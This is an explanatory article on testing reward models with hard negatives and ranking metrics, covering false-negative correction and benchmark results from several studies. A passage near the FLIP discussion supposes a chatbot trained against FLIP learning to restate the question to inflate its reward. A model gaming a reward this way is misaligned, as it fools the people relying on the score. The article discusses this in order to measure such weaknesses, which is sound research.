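A test builder can check a list-based test in a few days. The best negatives to check are those that reward models rank above the target, since they lower MRR the most. The builder should also check a random sample of all the negatives, because the top-ranked ones will contain more false negatives than the rest, and checking only those would overstate how common false negatives are overall.

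The judges should see one question and one answer at a time, without votes, labels or any sign of the answer's source. They should say whether it answers the question fully, partly or not at all. Some of the answers should be targets. If judges reject many of those, the targets are weak or the judges are unreliable. The 422 forced choices could not show this. Having two people judge each answer gives a measure of their disagreement.

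The builder should then publish the rate with its margin of error. If 24 of 300 randomly drawn negatives turn out to be good answers, the rate is 8%, give or take 3 points.

For MRR with a single target, the simplest fix for false negatives is to remove them, since giving them a better grade would not change the target's rank. For NDCG, it is better to keep them and base their gain on the judges' grades. Publishing the scores before and after the correction shows how much the wrong labels affected the results.

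The choice of which negatives to check can bias the test. Suppose a list contains two false negatives, G and H. Model X ranks G first and the target second, while Model Y ranks H first and the target second, so both have a reciprocal rank of 0.5. If the builder checks only the negatives that Model Y ranks high, the builder removes H but keeps G. Model Y then scores 1 and Model X still scores 0.5, although both had ranked a false negative first.

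Removing everything that one model ranks high, without any human judgement, is even worse, because it also deletes the real hard negatives that the model wrongly ranked high. Rerankers are also unreliable at detecting false negatives. Thakur and colleagues tested six on the false negatives that GPT-4o had confirmed, and the best detected only 52.5% of them in FiQA and 63.8% in HotpotQA.

The remedy is to pool the top-ranked negatives of every model compared and judge them all. Any model tested later needs the same check on its top-ranked negatives, or it will lose points for good answers that no earlier model ranked highly.

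## How open-source reward models rank answers against hard negatives

Rosset and colleagues tested two open-source reward models on their lists, along with GPT-4 and several models of their own. One open-source model came from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. The other came from StackLLaMA, Hugging Face's project to train a language model to answer Stack Exchange questions. Both have about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, but their scores are still useful because the experiment shows what a reward model can and can't learn from votes.

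### The 2023 results

The table gives MRR on the five ranking sets and pairwise accuracy on WebGPT's answer pairs. The first two rows are the reference levels worked out earlier, one for a random order and one for a model that puts every real answer above every negative but orders the real answers at random. T5-base is a small language model with about 220 million parameters.

| Ranked by | Stack Exchange | r/ELI5 | r/Science | r/History | MS MARCO | WebGPT pairs |
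|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 50% |
| Relevance only | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Answer length | 0.150 | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.150 | – | 56.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.250 | 0.127 | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.040 | 76.5% |
| StackLLaMA | 0.268 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.098 | 0.034 | 56.1% |
| GPT-4, listwise | 0.455 | 0.396 | 0.351 | 0.378 | – | – |
| T5-base, votes only | 0.312 | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.240 | 0.039 | 51.1% |
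| T5-base, votes and related-question negatives | 0.643 | 0.545 | 0.532 | 0.631 | 0.161 | 55.7% |
| T5-base, all training pairs | 0.646 | 0.536 | 0.516 | 0.617 | 0.231 | 58.1% |
| Llama-7B, all training pairs | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.696 | 0.375 | 59.9% |

On Stack Exchange, both open models rank answers better than a random order would, but score far below the relevance-only level. A model would get an MRR of 0.25 if it ranked the highest-voted answer fourth every time, typically below answers to other questions.

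On Reddit, StackLLaMA's rankings are close to random. Its developers trained it on Stack Exchange votes, and whatever it learned there about popular answers did not carry over. OpenAssistant does better, especially on r/History, but its MRR of 0.127 on r/ELI5 is only a little above chance. This can be harder to see from NDCG, because even a random order scores well above zero. OpenAssistant's NDCG on r/ELI5 is 0.347, and a random order would score somewhere between 0.26 and 0.43, depending on the gains.

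GPT-4 scores below the relevance-only level on all four sets it was tested on, and those levels are probably underestimates. The format may partly explain this, since ordering more than forty long answers in one response is much harder than comparing two. False negatives will also have lowered its score. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could have judged the answers one at a time.

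The models rank in a very different order on the WebGPT pairs. OpenAssistant leads with 76.5%. T5-base with related-question negatives gets 55.7%, although its MRR is more than two and a half times OpenAssistant's on every ranking set.

That contrast is weaker evidence against pairwise accuracy than it seems, because OpenAssistant's training data included the WebGPT comparisons. Both answers in a WebGPT pair also address the question, so being good at rejecting answers to other questions doesn't help a model there. Even picking the longer answer achieves 56.7% accuracy, slightly better than T5-base with related-question negatives. The preferred answers averaged 137 words and the rejected ones 127.

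### What related-question negatives add in training

The models in the first two T5-base rows of the table differ only in their training pairs. Rosset and colleagues started both from the same T5-base and trained them for 16,000 steps, but included answers to related questions in only one model's pairs. Including those answers raised MRR from 0.312 to 0.643 on Stack Exchange and almost fivefold on r/ELI5.

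Model size mattered less than training on related-question negatives. StackLLaMA, which was also trained on Stack Exchange votes, scored slightly lower than the votes-only T5-base despite having about thirty times as many parameters. With all the training pairs, replacing T5-base with Llama-7B raised MRR on Stack Exchange by 0.10, about a third of the gain from the related-question negatives.

A small calculation suggests what the low-scoring models were missing. Suppose a model could recognise the most popular answer to any question but could not see which question was being asked. A Stack Exchange list contains the target and the best answers to ten neighbouring questions. The model would put those eleven answers first, in random order, and its expected reciprocal rank would be

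H₁₁ / 11 = 3.02 / 11 = 0.27

OpenAssistant scored 0.25 and StackLLaMA 0.27. The closeness is partly luck, since no model can spot popular answers perfectly and these two surely use the question somewhat. But a model could reach either score while ignoring the question.

This is probably because the voting pairs lack off-topic answers, so a model can predict many of the votes without using the question. T5-base could evidently compare an answer with its question, since it did so once its training pairs required it.

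### A higher MRR without better judgement of chatbots

Training T5-base to reject answers to other questions did not improve its agreement with human preferences between chatbot answers. Rosset and colleagues also collected these preferences, for answers that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot, had written to 500 difficult research questions. At least three annotators judged each pair. The table shows how often T5-base agreed with the majority as its training included more kinds of pair, compared with 50% for guessing.

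| Training pairs | MRR on Stack Exchange | Agreement with people on chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.312 | 38.3% |
| … plus related-question negatives | 0.643 | 34.2% |
| … plus ChatGPT answers written with and without search results | 0.655 | 56.5% |
| … plus falsified answers, and answers based on irrelevant passages | 0.658 | 65.9% |
| … plus answers that merge the two most popular ones | 0.646 | 66.8% |

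The related-question negatives doubled MRR and lowered agreement by four points. The first two models did worse than guessing, so they tended to rank the answer people liked less higher. In pairs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT answers, people chose GPT-4's 94% of the time, but the second model agreed with the majority only 16% of the time.

Rosset and colleagues attribute much of this to style. The first two models were trained only on answers written by people, and chatbots write differently. Agreement rose above 50% once the training pairs included ChatGPT's answers, while MRR on Stack Exchange barely changed. The full T5-base model reached 66.8%, slightly more than GPT-4's 65.4%, although GPT-4 rated 8.9% of the pairs as ties. A ranking test with human-written answers would have shown almost none of this improvement.

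### Ranking web passages on MS MARCO

The open models did worst on MS MARCO. OpenAssistant's MRR of 0.040 is what a model would get by ranking the right passage 25th every time. BM25 scored 0.184 on the same lists, even though it was at a disadvantage because every negative was a passage it had rated highly.

Training on related-question negatives raised T5-base's score from 0.039 to 0.161, but it still did not beat BM25. None of its training data at that stage came from MS MARCO, so the improvement carried over to new text and to a different kind of negative.

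The next two additions to the training data, ChatGPT's answers and their falsified versions, lowered MRR to 0.094, perhaps because they taught the model to prefer chatbot prose, which MS MARCO's passages don't resemble.

T5-base scored higher than BM25 only after it was trained to prefer relevant evidence over irrelevant evidence. Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each of a set of questions from MS MARCO's training set twice, once using relevant passages and once using only irrelevant ones, and trained the reward model to prefer the first answer. They also trained it on pairs of the passages themselves. Its MRR rose to 0.250, and the Llama-7B version reached 0.375. Because the models had trained on MS MARCO data, these results don't show that they would beat BM25 on an unfamiliar search collection.

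### Was the comparison fair?

The Stack Exchange test favored the winning reward models, which had been trained on the same website with negatives found by the same search. OpenAssistant and StackLLaMA had no comparable training.

T5-base with related-question negatives scored between 0.53 and 0.63 on Reddit, which the winning models had not trained on, compared with 0.64 on Stack Exchange, so it kept most of its advantage on the new site. However, the negatives came from the same procedure on both sites, so any false negatives in the lists favour models that have learned to reject such answers.

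The two T5-base models avoid most of these objections because they share a starting point, a source and a training length. They are good evidence that votes alone teach a model little about whether an answer fits the question. But this is weak evidence that OpenAssistant was a bad reward model for its intended use, because a chatbot asked about a jumper will seldom reply about a tablecloth. A reward model that judges this fit poorly might still pick well among a chatbot's answers. Rosset and colleagues did not train a chatbot with any of the reward models, so their results can't show whether it would.

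### Taking the question away

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether reward models use the question when judging solutions to maths problems. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. They then repeated the selection with the question deleted, and again with the question replaced by one from a different problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four maths benchmarks. The Llama-3.1 reward model chose from eight solutions by a weak 1-billion-parameter model, while Skywork-o1 chose from sixteen by a much stronger one.

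| What the reward model saw | Llama-3.1 reward model | Skywork-o1 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Real question and solution | 35.2 | 67.4 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0 | 64.7 |

Without the question, the Llama-3.1 reward model kept 7.4 points of its 10.4-point gain, and Skywork-o1 kept nearly all of its smaller gain. In a test with another Skywork-o1 model, deleting the question changed the ranking of the solutions less than deleting half of the solution steps did.

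Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem. However, the last row of the table shows that supplying a wrong question removed almost all the benefit of selection, so the models do use the question when one is present. Changing only the numbers in the question also shifted the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

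A better explanation for why deleting the question had little effect is that every candidate was an attempt at the same problem. A maths solution usually repeats the numbers it starts from, so a reader can find many of its mistakes without seeing the problem. This doesn't work for related-question negatives, since an answer like the tablecloth advice contains no mistakes. Deleting the question should therefore lower a good reward model's scores far more on a list of hard negatives than it did on maths problems.

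### How to check whether a model uses the question

The simplest way to check whether a reward model uses the question is to have it rank the same lists with and without the question. On the Stack Exchange lists, even a model that judged popularity perfectly would get an MRR of only about 0.27 without the question. If a model scores 0.60 with the question and 0.25 without, the question accounts for most of its success. If the two scores are about the same, the model is ranking by something else. However, a model could also score badly without the question because the input is unfamiliar.

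Swapping questions avoids that problem. The tester takes two similar questions and an answer to each, and scores both answers under both questions. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Question about the jumper | Question about the tablecloth |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper answer | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Tablecloth answer | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Each answer scores 1.0 higher under its own question than under the other, so the model uses the question. But the tablecloth answer has the higher average score, 3.9 against 2.5, perhaps because it reads better. This difference of 1.4 is larger than the 1.0 gain from matching the question, so the tablecloth answer ranks first even when the question is about the jumper. A model can therefore use the question and still fail the ranking test. Across many such pairs, the tester can compare the typical gain from matching the question with the typical difference between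 the answers' average scores.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a swap of this kind, done to test for bias, on a current open model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The two versions of each prompt differed only in a person's race or gender. Answers written for the "white" version scored 0.331 higher when paired with that version than with the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" version also scored higher when paired with the "white" one, but only by 0.153. The bonus for matching an answer with its own prompt is half the difference between these figures, or about 0.09. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15.

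The rest of the race effect, about 0.24, is a constant preference for the "white" version. It would not change a ranking, because all the candidates in a list share one question. The matching bonus is small, as it should be when two prompts are nearly identical. The bonus shows that this reward model responds to fine details of a prompt, but not whether it responds strongly enough to rank forty well-written answers to other questions below the correct one.

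Ranking the candidates by length alone requires no model, so any reward model should beat this baseline comfortably. On Stack Exchange, the baseline scores 0.150, which makes StackLLaMA's 0.268 less impressive than a comparison with chance suggests. On r/ELI5 and r/Science, ranking by length does worse than chance, so a reward model that strongly favors long answers would be at a disadvantage there.

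Word overlap is a useful second baseline. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it as the share of an answer's words that also occur in the question. In the wine example, the insurer's sentence scores 6/18 = 0.33 and the correct advice scores 4/19 = 0.21, so ranking by overlap would put the insurer's sentence first. A reward model that ranks no better than word overlap across a whole test set is probably matching words.

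Rewording the questions is also a useful check. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the inputs of reward models in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some leading models lost a lot of accuracy, occasionally falling well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard, a group of tricky pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. If a target answer drops from first to tenth when "get out" becomes "remove", its original rank depended partly on the wording.

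### Scores on neighbouring instructions

LLMBar-Neighbor gives a rough idea of how other open models handle related-question negatives. Each of its 134 pairs contains a plain answer to the instruction and a more polished answer to a similar instruction. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) included it in RewardBench, on which they tested more than 80 models, including the same OpenAssistant model that Rosset and colleagues had used. The table compares accuracy on LLMBar-Neighbor with accuracy on 358 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers.

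| Model | Ordinary chat pairs | LLMBar-Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 6.9B | 92.5% | 20.9% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 31.3% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 99.4% | 52.2% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 35.5% | 75.4% |

OpenAssistant chose the answer to the wrong instruction in almost four pairs out of five. A score below 50% is less surprising here than elsewhere because Zeng and colleagues kept only the pairs that misled ChatGPT. Still, the result confirms on different data that the model's low ranks on Stack Exchange were not due to chance. Accuracy on ordinary chat pairs did not reveal the problem, since FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM was nearly perfect on those but close to guessing on LLMBar-Neighbor.

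Among the models trained specifically as reward models, ArmoRM scored highest on LLMBar-Neighbor. The two Qwen models scored higher still, but they are chatbots, which Lambert and colleagues turned into reward models with a formula from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training chatbots on preference pairs. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a question, the score is

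β × log(π(answer | question) / π_ref(answer | question))

where π is the probability that the chatbot gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability from the model it started as, and β is a constant. An answer scores well if the chatbot's later training made it more likely.

The Qwen scores probably overstate how well these models use the question. In 100 of the ordinary pairs, one answer came from GPT-4 Turbo and the other from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat chose GPT-4 Turbo's answer in only 9. The right answers in LLMBar-Neighbor also come from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, so a model that scores weak writing higher would do well there without using the instruction. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen chose GPT-4 Turbo's answer in 64 pairs, so a preference for weak writing explains less of its score. ArmoRM chose it in 97, so its 67.9% is more convincing.

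With only 134 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 8 points. Land and Bikel found that a handful of the labels are wrong. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two Qwen models, but not the gap between OpenAssistant and ArmoRM.

The prompt makes a large difference for judges that take instructions. GPT-4 scored 64.2% on LLMBar-Neighbor when Zeng and colleagues simply asked it to pick the better answer. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when they added general rules, including one to prioritize whether the answer honestly carries out the instruction, and to 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer before judging. GPT-4 could evidently already detect many of the mismatches with the instruction but gave them too little weight. A conventional reward model doesn't take such rules, so its developers have to correct the weighting in training.

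Small judges have improved since then. *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (2025) reports that a judge built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on LLMBar-Neighbor. *VERA* (2026) reports a new method that raised average accuracy on LLMBar's four adversarial subsets, which include Neighbor, from 59.6% to 65.0% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and from 57.1% to 70.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. LLMBar's pairs date from 2023 but are still hard for judges of this size. These judges compare two answers at a time, so their scores don't apply to models that score each answer alone.

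No published work appears to test Skywork-Reward-V2, or any other current open reward model, on long lists of related-question negatives like those of Rosset and colleagues. Current models are trained on more varied data than Stack Exchange votes, and they may well no longer have the weakness seen in 2023. The Stack Exchange archive is public, so a researcher could build similar lists to test this.

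### Guessing the question from the answer

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) introduce FLIP, a method that makes the rewards from small language models depend on the question without training the models. The model is given only the answer and generates a guess at the instruction behind it. The reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction, so an answer to a different question should lead to a different guess and a low reward.

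FLIP measures similarity with the F1 score, which for two texts is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the guess + words in the real instruction)

The real question, "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?", has 11 words. A model might guess "How do I get wine out of a wool jumper?" from the advice about cold water and wool detergent. All ten words of the guess occur in the question, so F1 is 20/21 = 0.95. It might guess "How do I get a stain out of a tablecloth?" from the boiling-water advice. Seven words match, so F1 is 14/21 = 0.67. The right answer scores higher, although much of the wrong answer's score comes from words like "how" and "of".

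Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2, where each question has four answers. They compared FLIP with three ways of using the same models as judges: rating each answer alone, ranking all four, and comparing them in pairs. The Focus part tests whether a model can find the good, on-topic answer. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths |
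|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Rating each answer | 19.5% | 16.4% | 12.2% | 21.2% |
| Ordering all four | 27.3% | 19.5% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Comparing pairs | 24.2% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| FLIP | 59.6% | 27.9% | 23.3% | 27.2% |

FLIP more than doubled the best judging score on Focus but stayed close to chance on the other three parts, so it adds little beyond a check on relevance. This fits the method, since an answer with one wrong fact usually still reveals which question it was meant for. But if someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is pandas, the model may infer that the question was about China.

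Part of the gain may come from small models being bad at the judging task. One 1-billion-parameter model chose the right answer on Focus only 2.1% of the time when comparing pairs, far below chance, which suggests it often failed to give a usable verdict. Guessing a question is easier to complete. The advantage shrinks in larger models. Qwen3-32B improved from 56.2% to 76.3% on Focus, but GPT-4.1 only from 73.4% to 75.0%. Wang and colleagues left trained reward models out of their main comparison, so these results don't show that FLIP ranks answers better than a model like Skywork-Reward-V2.

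FLIP also raised a chatbot's average score on five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.9 when used with Qwen3-4B to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. Having Qwen3-4B rate answers directly raised the average to 64.1.

A language model trained against FLIP could learn to restate the question in its answer, making the question easy to guess. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction into a wrong answer. In their tests of this and other manipulations, FLIP lost accuracy but still outperformed the judges. FLIP also doesn't suit requests that a chatbot should refuse, because the request may be harder to guess from a good refusal than from a harmful answer.

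Short answers are another weak point for FLIP, whose advantage was greatest when the answers were long. "Take it to a dry cleaner and point out the stain" is a valid answer to the jumper question, but it mentions neither wine nor wool. From that answer, a model might generate the question "What should I do about a stain on my clothes?", which shares only three words with the original question and gets an F1 of 0.29. The boiling-water advice, at 0.67, would rank above it.

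## Ranking several answers to the same question, and what the score predicts

In best-of-N sampling and RLHF, a reward model mostly has to choose among answers to the same question that are all on topic but not all right. For example, a chatbot asked how to get red wine out of a wool jumper might well write "Blot up the wine, rinse the jumper in hot water with a little wool detergent and dry it flat." This is the correct answer with "cold" changed to "hot", and it could shrink the jumper. Several newer ranking tests therefore use wrong or weaker answers to the same question as their hard negatives.

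### One correct solution among ten

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, an early test of this kind, to avoid two faults in the maths part of RewardBench. RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. People tend to skip steps, so the correct solution is usually shorter, and a reward model can pick it without checking the maths. Each problem also has only one wrong solution, which is a very small sample of the mistakes a reward model will have to score.

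Each problem in RewardMATH has one correct solution and nine wrong ones. According to *AceMath* (2024), the correct one is GPT-4's rewrite of a human solution, which brings its style closer to that of the wrong ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that the wrong solutions come from 14 language models, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 483 problems. Kim and colleagues count how often the correct solution ranks first, and add MRR as a less strict measure. If the solutions were ranked at random, the correct one would rank first 10% of the time and MRR would average 0.29.

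Accuracy on RewardBench's maths pairs had passed 95%, but *AceMath* reports that most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Part of the drop comes from having to rank the correct solution above nine wrong ones instead of one. A model that won 95% of its pairs, with independent errors, would beat all nine only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). Under the same assumption, a score of 30% corresponds to winning about 87.5% of pairs, so the wrong solutions in RewardMATH do seem harder to reject, though by less than the drop from 95% to 30% suggests.

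The order of the models changed too. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench, scored lower than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which was last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-Reward came first.

### Judges that give the same grade to everything

Language models acting as judges did worst on RewardMATH, and most of those outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero. They graded each solution separately, and most gave the correct and wrong solutions the same grade. Kim and colleagues count a tie for first place as a failure, so a judge that gives every solution an 8 scores 0%, which is below chance. Averaging over the ways of breaking the ties would raise its score only to chance.

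*RMGAP*, the four-answer test by Zhou and Li, includes several ways of getting scores from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Scoring method | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Grading each answer separately | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Judging all four answers together | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Using the probability of particular words as the score | 66.8% | 43.8% |

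Grading each answer separately does worse than guessing, most likely because tied grades count as losses here too. Word probabilities almost never tie. The model evidently had some information about which answer was better, but the coarse grades discarded most of it.

### One right answer among four

A program can check answers to maths problems, but extending the design to ordinary questions takes more work because somebody has to establish that the other answers are worse. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 questions, about 70% of which real users had typed into a chatbot. The labelling method varies with the type of question. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Two language models have to agree on whether an answer to a factual question is accurate. The researchers checked every maths item by hand.

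Five of the six parts have one right answer among four. The table gives the scores of some open reward models.

| Reward model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 37.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 93.3 | 69.9 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
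| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.6 | 82.2 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 41.9 | 66.3 |

The wrong answers in Focus resemble related-question negatives, since Malik and colleagues obtained them by having a language model alter the question slightly. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B picks the right answer over three of these negatives 96% of the time. This is the best available sign that newer open models have largely overcome the weakness that Rosset and colleagues found in 2023. But if the model's errors were independent, it would rank the right answer first in only about 60% of lists with 40 such negatives.

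The same model scores 42.5% on precise instructions, where all four answers are on topic but three break a rule. So a reward model can be very good at matching answers to questions and still miss a simple violation in an on-topic answer.

The Ties part has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, which is the same as a perfect NDCG when all right answers have equal gain. The gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one must also be larger than the spread among the right answers. For example, a reward model might give "red" 4.0, "green" 3.5, "violet" 3.0 and "brown" 2.8. The order is perfect, but the right answers are spread over 1.0, while "violet" is only 0.2 above "brown". A chatbot trained on these scores would learn mainly to answer "red". Ranking metrics can't detect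 this fault because they use only the order of the scores.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 49 kinds of request, 37 that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. Fourteen language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4 graded them out of five. The researchers used the grades to build pairs and lists, where each list has a winner and at least two lower-graded answers. Reward models scored 17.5% lower on the lists than on the pairs on average, and their scores varied more on the lists. The labels are noisier than a maths answer key, since people agreed with GPT-4's preference on only 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

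### Putting long reports in order

A chatbot's answer may now be a research report of several thousand words. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected reports from "deep research" systems, which search the web repeatedly and write up what they find. The test has 160 pairs of reports, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. Reports in the same group differ in length by no more than 10%, so picking the longest one helps little.

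Besides best-of-N accuracy, Liu and colleagues report how often a model puts the whole group in exactly the right order:

| Model | Pairs | Best of three | Order of three | Best of four | Order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (judge) | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
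| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 66.7% | 47.8% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 63.8% | 49.3% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 12.1% |

FsfairX is within five points of Skywork-Reward-V2 on pairs, but 17 points behind at picking the best of three. The pairs and the groups contain different reports, which may partly explain why the gap is wider on groups. The different reports must also be why a few models do better on groups of three than on pairs, because scoring the best report above two others is harder than scoring it above one.

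Every model is far less accurate at putting four reports in the exact order than at comparing pairs. The chance level also falls, from 50% to 4.2%, so a score of 30% is still about seven times better than guessing. Exact-order scoring penalizes swapping the two worst reports as much as ranking the worst one first, whereas the swap would barely change NDCG. With only 33 groups of four, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 17 points.

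On the pairs and groups of three, the judges outperform the trained reward models by more than this uncertainty could explain. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded many of the reports that the labels come from, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may have scored higher because it grades similarly to Pro, a related model.

### Comparing open models across the tests

Few reward models appear in all of these benchmarks, so the table includes those that appear in at least two. It gives best-of-N accuracy for every benchmark except *RewardBench 2*, for which it gives the average of the six parts.

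| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMB (helpfulness) | RMGAP | DeepResearch (best of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | – | – | 69.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 47.2 | – | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | – | 45.3 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 62.7 | 42.1 | – |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 63.6 | – | 63.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 46.6 | 66.7 |

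Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores nine points higher than ArmoRM on *RewardBench 2* but 16 points lower on *RMB*. A builder choosing between the two models by score would therefore pick a different one depending on the benchmark. The tests differ in questions, answers and labels, and we can't tell which of these differences caused the reversal.

Even within one benchmark, an average score can hide that models which do better on one goal tend to do worse on another. Among the ten best models on *RMB*, the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings was −0.57. Starling-RM-34B ranked first among trained reward models on harmlessness but was only middling on helpfulness.

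Reward models score lowest on *RMGAP*, probably because none of its answers is bad. Each of the four answers suits a different version of the prompt, so a model can't pick the right one by judging general quality. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose correctly on 56% of the chat prompts but only 42% of the reasoning prompts, where it had to choose between, for example, a terse and a chatty solution to the same problem.

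### Why these tests seldom use MRR or NDCG

Of the tests above, only RewardMATH reports MRR for the ranked answers. One reason is that MRR adds little when the list is short. If a model ranks the right answer first on a share a of four-answer lists, the right answer is second, third or fourth on the rest, so

a + (1 − a)/4 ≤ MRR ≤ a + (1 − a)/2

For an accuracy of 70%, MRR must lie between 0.775 and 0.85, so it adds little information beyond accuracy. NDCG adds even less, because it needs grades for the answers and most of these tests have only one right answer and several wrong ones.

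Best-of-N accuracy is also easier to interpret. It is the share of questions on which a user would get the right answer, and its chance level is one divided by the number of candidates. It also works for a judge that names the best answer without ranking the rest. But it gives no credit for near misses, so a model that always ranks the right answer second scores the same as one that always ranks it last. On lists of ten or more, where those two models would have very different MRRs, it makes sense to report both accuracy and MRR.

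### Does pairwise accuracy predict a better chatbot?

A high ranking score is useful only if it leads to better answers from a chatbot. Researchers have checked whether it does by comparing reward models' test scores with the results of best-of-N sampling or training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which people voted on the trained chatbots. The table includes two further studies. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common training algorithm for RLHF.

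| Study | Test score | Use | Correlation | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N; PPO | Spearman 0.75; 0.61 | 10 |
| Frick and colleagues | Mainly pairwise accuracy | DPO training | Pearson 0.77 | 9 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 average | Best-of-16 | Pearson 0.87 | 113 |
| Ma and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-16; PPO | Spearman 0.26; 0.37 | 6 |

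Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated one of the ten as the true measure of quality and used each of the other nine to improve a chatbot. Repeating this with each of the ten as the true measure gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated the chatbot's improvement as a share of the improvement from training with the true measure. If training with the true measure raised the chatbot's score from 1 to 3 and training with another reward model raised it from 1 to 2, the share would be 0.5.

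They call the link with accuracy weak, but a correlation of 0.75 is stronger than that suggests. Their more convincing point is that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. In one comparison, the answers chosen by several reward models with accuracies of roughly 70% to 80% kept improving as N grew. In another, with a different judge and accuracies in the same range, the answers chosen by nearly all the models improved at first and then got worse.

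The experiment is limited because its "true judge" was itself a reward model, and the other reward models differed from it only by random label errors. Real reward models also share systematic faults, such as a bias toward long answers, that flipped labels would not produce.

### Do several candidates predict better than two?

Wen and colleagues also tested MRR and NDCG directly, on sets with five answers per question. The correlations with the results were:

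| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| MRR | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |

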